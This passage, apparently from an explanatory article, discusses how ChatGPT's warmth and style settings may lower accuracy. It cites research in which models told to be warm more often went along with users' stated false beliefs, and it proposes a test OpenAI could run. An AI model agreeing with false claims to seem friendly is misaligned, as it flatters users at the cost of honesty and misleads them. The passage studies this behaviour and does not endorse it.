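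Even a setting meant only for style can affect accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also told three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. This generally had a smaller and less consistent effect than training. But when users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. If ChatGPT's styles work by adding similar instructions, they could have the same side effect. Stored information about a user can also matter, as memory profiles did in the study by Calacci and colleagues.

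OpenAI could test whether these settings affect accuracy by giving ChatGPT the same true and false claims under each one. The seven remaining styles, with three levels each of warmth and enthusiasm, make 63 combinations, but OpenAI could start with the warmest and the coolest. Its announcement of the GPT-5.1 styles doesn't include such a comparison. If, for example, ChatGPT accepted 14% of false claims under the warmest combination and 8% under the coolest, people who chose a friendlier ChatGPT would unknowingly be choosing a less accurate one.
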